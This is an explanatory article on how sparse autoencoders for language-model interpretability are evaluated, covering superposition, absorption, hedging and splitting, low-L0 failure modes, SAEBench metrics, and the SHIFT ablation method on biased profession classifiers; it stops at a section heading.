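# Disentanglement metrics for sparse autoencoders: what they measure beyond sparsity and reconstruction

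## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would make its features disentangled?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs hoping that the directions will each stand for one concept a person can name, such as "the text is in French". If they do, researchers can see which concepts a model uses on a given input and change one without disturbing the rest.

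Developers train SAEs, and usually rank them, on sparsity (how few directions they use) and fidelity (how closely the sum of those directions matches the original activity). Disentanglement, the separation of different concepts into different parts of the SAE, is a further property. It is hard to establish for a particular SAE and needs its own metrics.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The list at a given layer is an activation, a vector x with d entries. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream (the main channel between layers) carries 512 numbers per token. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons.

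Interpreting a model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so we can't tell from its firing alone which of them caused it.

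A leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present in most inputs, the network stored only the two most important. When the features were absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

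The pentagon shows why single coordinates are hard to read. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and one lies along the horizontal axis. The horizontal coordinate then picks up that feature with weight 1, its two neighbours with weight 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) and the other two with weight −0.81, so all five features affect the same number. This overlap, called interference, is the drawback of superposition.

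Two things keep interference between features low in large models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so each overlap can be small. Sparse features also seldom occur together, so the overlaps seldom add up. It follows, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap.

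### From activation to latents and back

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, we can try to recover that set. An SAE does this with an encoder, a decoder, and a hidden layer between them that is usually much wider than the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units on a layer of 512 neurons. The hidden units are called latents. Many papers call them "features", which blurs a distinction that matters for evaluation, because a latent is only a candidate for a true feature, which is a direction the model itself uses.

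Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the paper that introduced the most widely used set of SAE tests, write the standard design as follows:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder matrix W_E compares the activation x with one stored pattern per latent, and the bias b_E sets how strong a match must be to turn the latent on. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so each latent is either off or on to some degree. The output, h, holds one value per latent.

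The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_D is one latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant offset b_D.

In the pentagon example, an SAE can recover a single active feature and filter out the interference. One such SAE has five latents whose decoder directions are the five corners. Its encoder patterns are those same directions multiplied by 1.447, and every encoder bias is −0.447. When one feature is present with value 1, its own latent is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, the two neighbouring latents are exactly 0, and the other two are negative until ReLU sets them to 0.

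When two features that are not neighbours on the pentagon occur together, their latents both fall below zero and stay off, and the latent of the absent feature between them fires at 0.447. This kind of encoder therefore depends on the sparsity that made superposition possible.

Training chooses the weights by minimising the loss L over a large sample of activations. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The term ‖h‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the latents' values, and the coefficient λ sets how much this sum adds to the loss. Developers want few active latents, but gradient descent can't minimise their number directly because it does not change when a value changes slightly, so they use the L1 norm instead.

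The substitution has side effects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, why developers fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Without that constraint, an SAE could halve all its latent values and double the length of its decoder directions. The output would stay the same and the penalty would drop by half, but the number of latents in use would not change.

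Even with the constraint, the sparsity penalty makes latent values too low. Suppose a single latent has exactly the right direction and the true magnitude is a. Minimising (a − h)² + λh gives h = a − λ/2 instead of a. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this effect, called shrinkage, distorts the reconstruction and harms the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

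Much of the work on new SAE types has gone into enforcing sparsity without shrinkage. Seven types recur in the comparisons:

- ReLU SAEs follow the standard design with the L1 penalty.
- Gated SAEs use one path to decide which latents fire and another to set how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the path that decides.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent; a value above it passes unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero.
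- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest encoder outputs on every input and set the rest to zero, which makes the L1 penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes, complex inputs can have more latents and simple ones fewer.
- P-anneal SAEs change the loss function, altering the sparsity penalty in the course of training.
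- Matryoshka SAEs train nested subsets of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with a non-zero value on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40 uses 40 of them on average to describe a token.

Fidelity has several measures, which differ in what they count as an error. Mean squared error averages the squared distance between x and x̂. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than returning the average activation every time. Both measures give equal weight to equally large errors, whether or not the direction of the error affects the model's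 output.

Loss recovered addresses that by running the model. Its raw material is the cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for poor predictions of the next token, where lower is better. The experimenter measures this loss under three conditions: with the original activation (H_orig), with the SAE's reconstruction in its place (H_SAE), and with the whole activation set to zero (H_zero). Then

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

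Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 with the original activation, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is (3.4 − 11.0) / (3.0 − 11.0) = 0.95. At another layer, zeroing the activation might raise the loss only to 5.0. The same increase from 3.0 to 3.4 would then give (3.4 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = 0.80. Because the score depends on how much zeroing raises the loss, it makes sense to compare SAEs by it only at the same place in the same model.

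Karvonen and colleagues give the score's range as 0 to 1 on the web page for their benchmark, but it can fall outside that range. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a value above 1 at one site in a Gemma model. The SAE's training text differed from the model's own, and replacing the activation at that site with its average lowered the loss. Under such conditions, a reconstruction that loses information can look like an improvement.

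There is a tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity, since more active latents allow a closer fit. This makes it hard to judge a method from one SAE's sparsity and fidelity scores, so researchers train several SAEs of the same type at different sparsity settings. They plot each SAE as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and a fidelity score on the vertical axis. The curve through the best points is the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

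In such a plot, one type is better than another on this measure only where its curve is higher at the same L0, and the curves can cross. If one type reaches 0.95 at an L0 of 40 and another reaches 0.96 at an L0 of 80, those two points don't show which is better, because the second type's extra 0.01 may come only from using 40 more latents. The far right of the plot is uninformative because a method can reconstruct activations well there without being sparse. Principal component analysis, a classical method that re-expresses data along its directions of greatest variance, reconstructs activations perfectly when it keeps all its components, at an L0 close to the full dimension d.

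The same caution applies to every other metric plotted against L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores correlate strongly with sparsity, and recommend comparing SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200 so that a change in sparsity is not mistaken for an improvement in method. They regard the frontier as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

### What disentanglement requires

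When a language model reads a collection of short biographies, labelled by the person's gender and profession, its activations will carry both concepts. In a disentangled SAE, one could find the latents for gender and switch them off, and the remaining latents would still distinguish nurses from professors. This depends on several requirements, which can fail separately.

Completeness means that a small set of latents captures all of a concept. If information about gender is spread across 300 latents, removing the ten most important leaves most of that information intact, even if each of the 300 encodes only gender.

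Isolation means that the latents that encode one concept do not encode others. A latent that fires on female nurses may carry information about both gender and profession, so removing it would damage both. An SAE can satisfy completeness but not isolation.

Completeness and isolation, as Karvonen and colleagues use the terms, describe where information is stored, while independent causal control describes how the model uses it. Changing a concept's latents should change the model's output on that concept but not on related concepts. In their example, an intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

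Karvonen and colleagues observe that changing a few key latents can be enough to alter a model's behaviour even when the concept is distributed over many, so control through a few latents does not show that they capture the whole concept. Latents can also organise information neatly without giving control over behaviour, because later layers may not use what the latents represent. Bricken and colleagues note that because an SAE is trained only on activations, its latents could in theory reflect structure in the text that plays no part in the model's computation.

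The requirements allow a concept to be represented by a small group of latents instead of just one, as long as the group is complete and does not overlap with the groups for other concepts.

### Why nobody can check it directly

The ideal test would compare an SAE's latents with the model's true features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assume that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors, and they want a dictionary in which each of these vectors has a close counterpart among the learned directions. Experimenters can count the matches in synthetic data because they choose the vectors themselves, but they have no list of the true vectors for a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, says this is why the field relies on proxy metrics and why benchmarking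 SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning.

Besides lacking data, researchers have not settled what would belong on the list of features. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, as properties that humans understand, or as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The first definition includes mixtures such as "cat plus car", which do not seem like features. The second excludes anything a model has discovered that people have not. Elhage and colleagues used the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

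Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide SAE training, as test loss guides ordinary training. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a combination of manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

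Researchers commonly use human-labelled concepts, such as professions, languages or first letters of words, as a substitute for true features. This makes measurement possible, but it requires assuming that the model's features are divided the same way as the labels. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. An SAE that recovered both perfectly would need two latents for the one label and would score slightly worse as a result.

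### Probes and zero ablation

Tests with labelled concepts use two tools. One is a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations. It computes a score p·x + c, where x is the activation vector and the vector p and constant c are learned from labelled examples. It classifies the concept as present when the score is positive. A probe can also take latent values as its input, and a sparse probe may use only k of them. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

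Zero ablation tests what depends on a latent by switching it off. The experimenter encodes an activation, sets the chosen latents to zero, decodes, and measures what has changed. Because reconstruction is imperfect, the decoded vector would differ from the original even with nothing switched off. In their ablation tests with probes, Karvonen and colleagues therefore add the original reconstruction error back, which confines the change to the chosen latents. If S is the chosen set and wᵢ the decoder direction of latent i, the edited activation is

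x′ = x − Σ hᵢwᵢ, summed over the latents i in S.

Substituting this into the probe shows that each ablated latent lowers the probe's score by hᵢ(p·wᵢ), its activation value times the overlap between its direction and the probe's. If a probe for "nurse" gives a score of 1.2, ablating a latent with value 3 and overlap 0.5 lowers the score by 1.5 to −0.3, which flips the answer from yes to no. If that latent came from the set chosen for gender, the flip would be evidence of poor isolation.

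Ablation can also act on the model itself. Bricken and colleagues set a single latent that fires on Arabic script to zero and ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. In one passage, predictions of all the Arabic tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop improved. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that fires on apostrophes, the score fell most for the token "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

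Zeroing latents is a demanding test of completeness, because a concept's influence disappears only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries it. It is also milder than the intervention in the loss-recovered formula, which replaces the entire activation with zeros. A sparse latent is off on most inputs, so zeroing it puts it in its usual state.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 to bring such tests together. It has eight metrics and more than 200 SAEs on which to compare them. The SAEs cover the seven types listed above, at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with target L0 values from 20 to 640. Each SAE takes its input from the residual stream at a middle layer of one of two open models, Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order,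 so differences in score should come from the SAE's design and settings.

The metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | Metric | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | A probe can classify a labelled concept from one or a few latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption (reported so that higher is better) | A general latent keeps firing where a more specific latent is also relevant |
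| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a short description which texts activate a latent |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | The model predicts almost as well from reconstructed activations |
| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppressing selected latents removes knowledge of one subject and spares others |
| Feature disentanglement | Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Ablating a few latents repairs a classifier that has learned a misleading cue |
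| Feature disentanglement | Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Ablating one class's latents harms that class's probe and not the others |
| Feature disentanglement (see below) | RAVEL | Editing latents changes one attribute of an entity and preserves the rest |

Karvonen and colleagues list unlearning, SCR and TPP under feature disentanglement when they describe the four groups, but they assign RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) to no group. They later count RAVEL among the disentanglement metrics when discussing their results. Its procedure supports that classification, since it is the most direct test of independent causal control in the set.

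Sparse probing and feature absorption are classed under concept detection, but both are also relevant to disentanglement as defined above. Sparse probing measures how concentrated a concept is in a few latents, which is part of completeness. Absorption is one way completeness can fail. The latent for a general concept does not activate on some instances of it because a more specific latent represents that concept's direction instead.

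## Why can sparsity and fidelity be good while concepts stay mixed?

An SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly at an L0 of 1. Karvonen and colleagues use this limiting case to show that a dictionary can have excellent sparsity and fidelity but explain nothing. One way to build such an SAE is to give each activation in the data its own latent, with a decoder direction that matches the activation's direction and a value equal to the activation's length. One latent fires on each token and the error is zero, but the SAE is a lookup table. The concept "the text is in French" would be split across a separate latent for every French token, and each of those latents would also carry everything else the model represents about its token.

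Real SAEs have far fewer latents than activations to fit, so they can't give each activation its own latent. They can still improve sparsity by using one latent to represent two concepts, or reduce reconstruction error by tilting a latent's direction towards a concept that has no latent of its own. Which concepts mix depends on how often they occur together and on the SAE's width and L0.

### Absorption

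Some concepts form a hierarchy. Every pig is a mammal, for example, so a true feature for "pig" never occurs without the one for "mammal". Karvonen and colleagues use this pair to illustrate feature absorption, a problem that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named and traced to the sparsity objective.

Suppose the concept "mammal" is present in 20 per cent of inputs and "pig" in 5 per cent, always together with "mammal". Each has strength 1 when present, and the model represents them as perpendicular unit vectors, m and g. If we ignore everything else, the activation is m for a mammal that is not a pig and m + g for a pig.

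A disentangled SAE has a "mammal" latent with decoder direction m and a "pig" latent with direction g. An alternative SAE has a latent for "mammal except pig", with direction m, and a latent for "pig with mammal", with direction m + g. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the alternative uses one latent for a pig instead of two:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
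|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal, not a pig | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Pig | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L0 | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The encoder can easily produce the gap in the "mammal" latent. If the latent's encoder pattern is m − g, its dot product with an ordinary mammal (m) is 1, and its dot product with a pig (m + g) is (m − g)·(m + g) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Gradient descent works with the L1 penalty and not with L0, but the L1 penalty is also lower for the absorbed dictionary. With separate latents, the sum of the latent values averages 0.25, the same as L0. In the absorbed dictionary, m + g has length √2, so an SAE with decoder directions of length 1 has to store (m + g)/√2 and give that latent a value of √2, about 1.41. The average sum is then 0.15 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.22.

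The penalty also falls steadily on the way from one dictionary to the other. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The encoder pattern of the general latent is m − δg and the decoder direction of the specific latent is g + δm, so reconstruction is perfect at every δ. They don't fix the length of the decoder directions, and they show that the expected penalty is

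p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. In the pig example this falls from 0.25 to 0.20 as δ rises from 0 to 1. With directions of length 1 it falls from 0.25 to 0.22, again without any bump in between. L0 itself stays at 0.25 until δ reaches 1, when the "mammal" latent finally goes silent on pigs. An SAE that starts with the right dictionary can therefore slide into the wrong one under the L1 penalty.

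The absorbed dictionary fails both requirements for disentanglement. Its "mammal" latent misses a quarter of all mammals, so switching that latent off leaves part of the concept in place. Switching off the "pig" latent removes "mammal" along with "pig".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When they made one feature occur only when another did, without changing how often it occurred, the SAE learned the absorbed pair and still recovered the other two features.

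The example is simpler than real data because it fixes the strengths of the features. A latent that stands for m + g can only add the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it makes errors when their strengths vary independently. Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature and found partial absorption. The general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, so it doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

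The main example from a language model concerns spelling. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one latent seems to stand for "starts with S" but doesn't fire on the token "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fires there instead. Its decoder direction is about a fifth as similar to the direction of a "starts with S" probe as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent on that token. Removing the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it eliminated this effect, so the model was using the letter information that the "short" latent carried in place of the main one.

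Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The tests included TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty but fix the number of active latents. Absorption probably lowers their reconstruction error because one latent is active where two would have been, so the SAE can use another latent to reduce the error elsewhere.

### Splitting and merging

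In feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues first described, a concept that has one latent in a narrow SAE has several narrower latents in a wider one. Sparsity and fidelity reward this too. Suppose there are ten equally common species of mammal, each adding its own direction of length 1 to m, and all eleven directions are perpendicular. Three dictionaries are possible:

- One latent for "mammal", with direction m, has an L0 of 1 on mammals and leaves a squared error of 1, because the species is missing.
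- Eleven latents, one for "mammal" and one for each species, have an L0 of 2 on mammals and no error.
- Ten latents, one for each combination of "mammal" and a species, have an L0 of 1 on mammals and no error.

The ten-latent dictionary scores best on the sparsity-fidelity frontier, although none of its latents represents "mammal". Anyone who finds all ten latents can still recover the concept. If the concept were split across three hundred species, a test that ablates twenty latents would miss most of it.

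Splitting can also be harmless. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to identify and people may want either the pair or the combined concept. They treat absorption as a worse form of splitting, because the general latent still looks complete when a researcher inspects the texts that activate it.

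Merging joins concepts that have no hierarchical relation. Suppose each text in a collection of biographies describes a man or a woman in one of five professions. Representing gender and profession separately takes seven latents, two of which fire on each text. An SAE with ten latents could instead use one for each combination, such as "female nurse", and only one would fire. If each concept always has the same strength, reconstruction is perfect in both cases. For two concepts with m and n values, separation takes m + n latents and merging takes m × n, so wider SAEs have more room to merge. Merging improves sparsity even if gender and profession are statistically independent in the texts. The merged SAE has no latents for gender alone, so it fails on isolation.

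Karvonen and colleagues list this composition of independent latents among the known problems with sparsity as a training target. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment by Bussmann and others, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A merged latent would split this way, but the experiment can't show that the first SAE did the merging, because the language model may well use a feature for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those of related concepts.

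### Hedging

Absorption, splitting and merging all reduce the number of active latents. An SAE with too few latents also mixes concepts to reduce its reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

The pig example shows how it works if we allow the SAE only one latent. A latent that points exactly along m reconstructs ordinary mammals perfectly and misses the g part of every pig, so the expected squared error is 0.05. Now tilt the latent towards g by an angle θ, and let its value be the activation's projection on the new direction. The expected error becomes

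0.15 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the new error on ordinary mammals and the second is the remaining error on pigs. The sum reaches its minimum, 0.035, at about 17°. The tilted latent fires on the same 20 per cent of inputs, so L0 is unchanged. The error is 30 per cent lower, but the latent now represents a mixture of roughly 0.96 "mammal" and 0.29 "pig".

Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data of this kind. One feature was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and a second was present only in a fifth of those. The latent's similarity to the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the first, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for those frequencies.

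Hedging can also occur between features that are correlated but not hierarchical. When two features tended to occur together, the latent for one included part of the other, although a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative part of the feature that had no latent of its own. A stronger penalty didn't help in that case, because a negative part doesn't make the latent fire more often. In both cases, an SAE with a latent for each feature learned them correctly.

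To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If an old latent held part of a concept that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new one's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the difference was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. Random directions are a fairly weak control, because trained directions and chance differences between two training runs probably both concentrate where activations vary most. Some of the difference at large widths may therefore not be hedging, but its decrease with width agrees with the toy experiments.

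Adding latents to an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same tradeoff within a single dictionary. Their nested training discourages absorption, but each inner subset acts as a very narrow SAE, which leads to hedging.

### When L0 is too low

An SAE with enough latents can run into a similar shortage if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong* using synthetic data with a known true L0, the average number of features present per input. In one experiment, five features were each present on 40 per cent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and the first feature was correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. Each of the latents for the other four features mixed in part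 of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation between the two features.

A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and a true L0 of 11. With L0 held to 5, the trained SAE mixed correlated features in its latents and had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. So mixed latents reconstructed better than the true features when L0 was too low.

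When two features are present but only one latent may fire, a latent that points between them keeps part of both, while one that points along either feature loses the other entirely. For two perpendicular features and one active latent, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true directions don't minimise the expected error if the features ever occur together. They also prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum, which explains why training moved away from the correct solution in the five-feature experiment.

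Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but it left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to the true value of 11 still had many wrong latents at the end of training, while one that started at 20 ended with the correct features.

This is a serious problem for comparing SAEs on the sparsity–fidelity frontier. At every L0 below the true L0, the hand-built SAE with the correct features had a higher reconstruction error than the trained SAE, so a method that recovered the true features would look worse in that part of the plot.

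How much this matters for existing SAEs depends on the true L0 of language models, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when latents mix the same features, and in the synthetic data it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that L0.

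If that estimate is right, most of the L0 range from 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons lies where mixing improves fidelity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that public SAEs commonly have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, though, and for one Gemma layer the curve was nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low rather than for finding an exact optimum. They also tested only a few layers, and their synthetic features all follow the assumption that concepts are linear directions.

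### Equal scores, different information

Two SAEs can have exactly the same sparsity and reconstruction error but keep different information. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* for linear readouts, which predict a target from an activation, as a probe does. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then compares their predictions. Both are fitted by ridge regression, which is linear regression that penalises large weights.

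The proposition states that for every strength of the ridge penalty there are two sparse codes with the same L0, the same decoder and the same squared error that preserve different readouts. The proof needs only two examples with two-dimensional activations. Each reconstruction enlarges one coordinate and leaves the other alone. With a ridge penalty of 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

| | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
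|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second activation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| L0 | | 1 | 1 |
| Total squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prediction for a target present only in the first example | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Prediction for a target present only in the second example | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last two rows give each readout's prediction on the example where its target is present. The ridge penalty keeps the original predictions at 0.50 instead of 1. Reconstruction A preserves the readout for the second target and changes the one for the first, and reconstruction B does the opposite. The distortion averaged over all possible targets is the same for both reconstructions, so even that average would not distinguish them.

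The result covers what information a reconstruction contains, but not how the latents divide that information. Both codes in the proof use one latent per coordinate, so neither mixes coordinates. The proposition also shows only that such a pair of codes exists, and doesn't establish how far apart two trained SAEs will be.

Deshpande added a term to the training loss for SAEs on GPT-2 small that penalises changes to readouts. Across three pairs of SAEs, this reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent, with reconstruction error no worse and nearly the same L0. Trained SAEs with similar sparsity and reconstruction error can therefore differ in what they preserve. But in one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, the SAE trained with the new loss did slightly worse over 60 families of concepts when probes were limited to five latents, so preserving readouts better had not concentrated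 the concepts in fewer latents.

### Missing the true features in synthetic data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs learned the true features when L0 was right, but their larger data set had twice as many dimensions as features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the task harder by placing 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They drew the feature directions at random and made each activation by summing an average of 20 features at varying strengths. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data.

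Korznikov and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In the constant-probability version, every feature was present on 0.625 per cent of inputs. In the variable-probability version, frequencies ranged from about 6 per cent down to about 3 in a million, to imitate the many rare features found in practice. For each true feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar decoder direction. A cosine similarity above 0.8 marks a close match.

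The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 across the two versions. In the version with constant probabilities, their explained variance was about 0.67, but they recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. The BatchTopK SAE had a close match for 3 of them, but the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent.

Neither absorption nor a wrong average L0 can explain these failures, because the features occurred independently and the settings matched the data. The TopK result also shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that training has less room to settle on a different dictionary because a TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents per input, but they did not test that explanation separately in this experiment.

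When feature probabilities varied, all four SAE types had an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is the more direct evidence against ranking SAEs by the frontier, because recovery differed about fivefold at the same target L0 and fidelity. It also shows that the training objective favours frequent features, since missing a feature that appears three times in a million inputs adds almost nothing to the average error.

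An explained variance of about 0.7 leaves almost a third of the variance unexplained, so the experiment does not show that an SAE with nearly perfect reconstruction would recover equally few features. The pig example addresses nearly perfect reconstruction for hierarchical concepts, because its absorbed dictionary has exactly zero error.

### What the frontier does show

Poor fidelity does reveal a defect. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is missing from the sum of its latents, so a concept that lies mostly in this error can't have a complete set of latents. The probe-based ablation tests add the error back, so the concept would remain whichever latents the experimenter ablated. In this sense the sparsity-fidelity frontier is a necessary test, as Karvonen and colleagues hold.

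A good SAE needs adequate fidelity at an L0 high enough to represent the features present in an input, but it doesn't need the highest sparsity-fidelity curve. The results on low L0 show that when L0 is below the true number of active features, an SAE with a lower curve may have the better dictionary.

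## Can a concept be removed by switching off a few latents?

Zero ablation on labelled biographies can show whether an SAE keeps gender and profession in different latents, which the sparsity–fidelity frontier cannot. If it does, zeroing the gender latents should stop a classifier from detecting gender without making it worse at recognising professions. Two SAEBench metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), use this principle to score SAEs. Both were developed from a method for repairing biased classifiers by hand.

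### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for classifiers that have learned a spurious cue, a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier should detect. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations, using only the male professors and female nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Gender then predicts the label as well as profession does, and the labels don't determine which one the classifier uses.

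They then searched SAEs at many places in the model for latents that affected the classifier's decisions, and examined the texts that activate each one. In Pythia-70M they found 67 such latents and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. In Gemma-2-2B they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set the irrelevant latents to zero and tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On that set, a classifier that ignores gender agrees with the gender label about half the time.

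| Accuracy on balanced biographies (%) | Pythia-70M, profession | Pythia-70M, gender | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

Ablating the same number of random latents changed almost nothing. Ablating neurons worked less well than ablating latents, even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the 55 neurons in Pythia-70M that mattered most for gender. Fixing these neurons at their average values raised profession accuracy to only 75.5 per cent and left gender accuracy at 73.2 per cent, because the neurons that mattered for gender also mattered for profession.

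The retraining row is for a classifier trained on the same biased biographies, but with activations from the ablated model. In Gemma-2-2B, retraining raised profession accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent, so the ablation had not destroyed the information about profession, but the old classifier could no longer use it well.

### From a human judge to an automatic score

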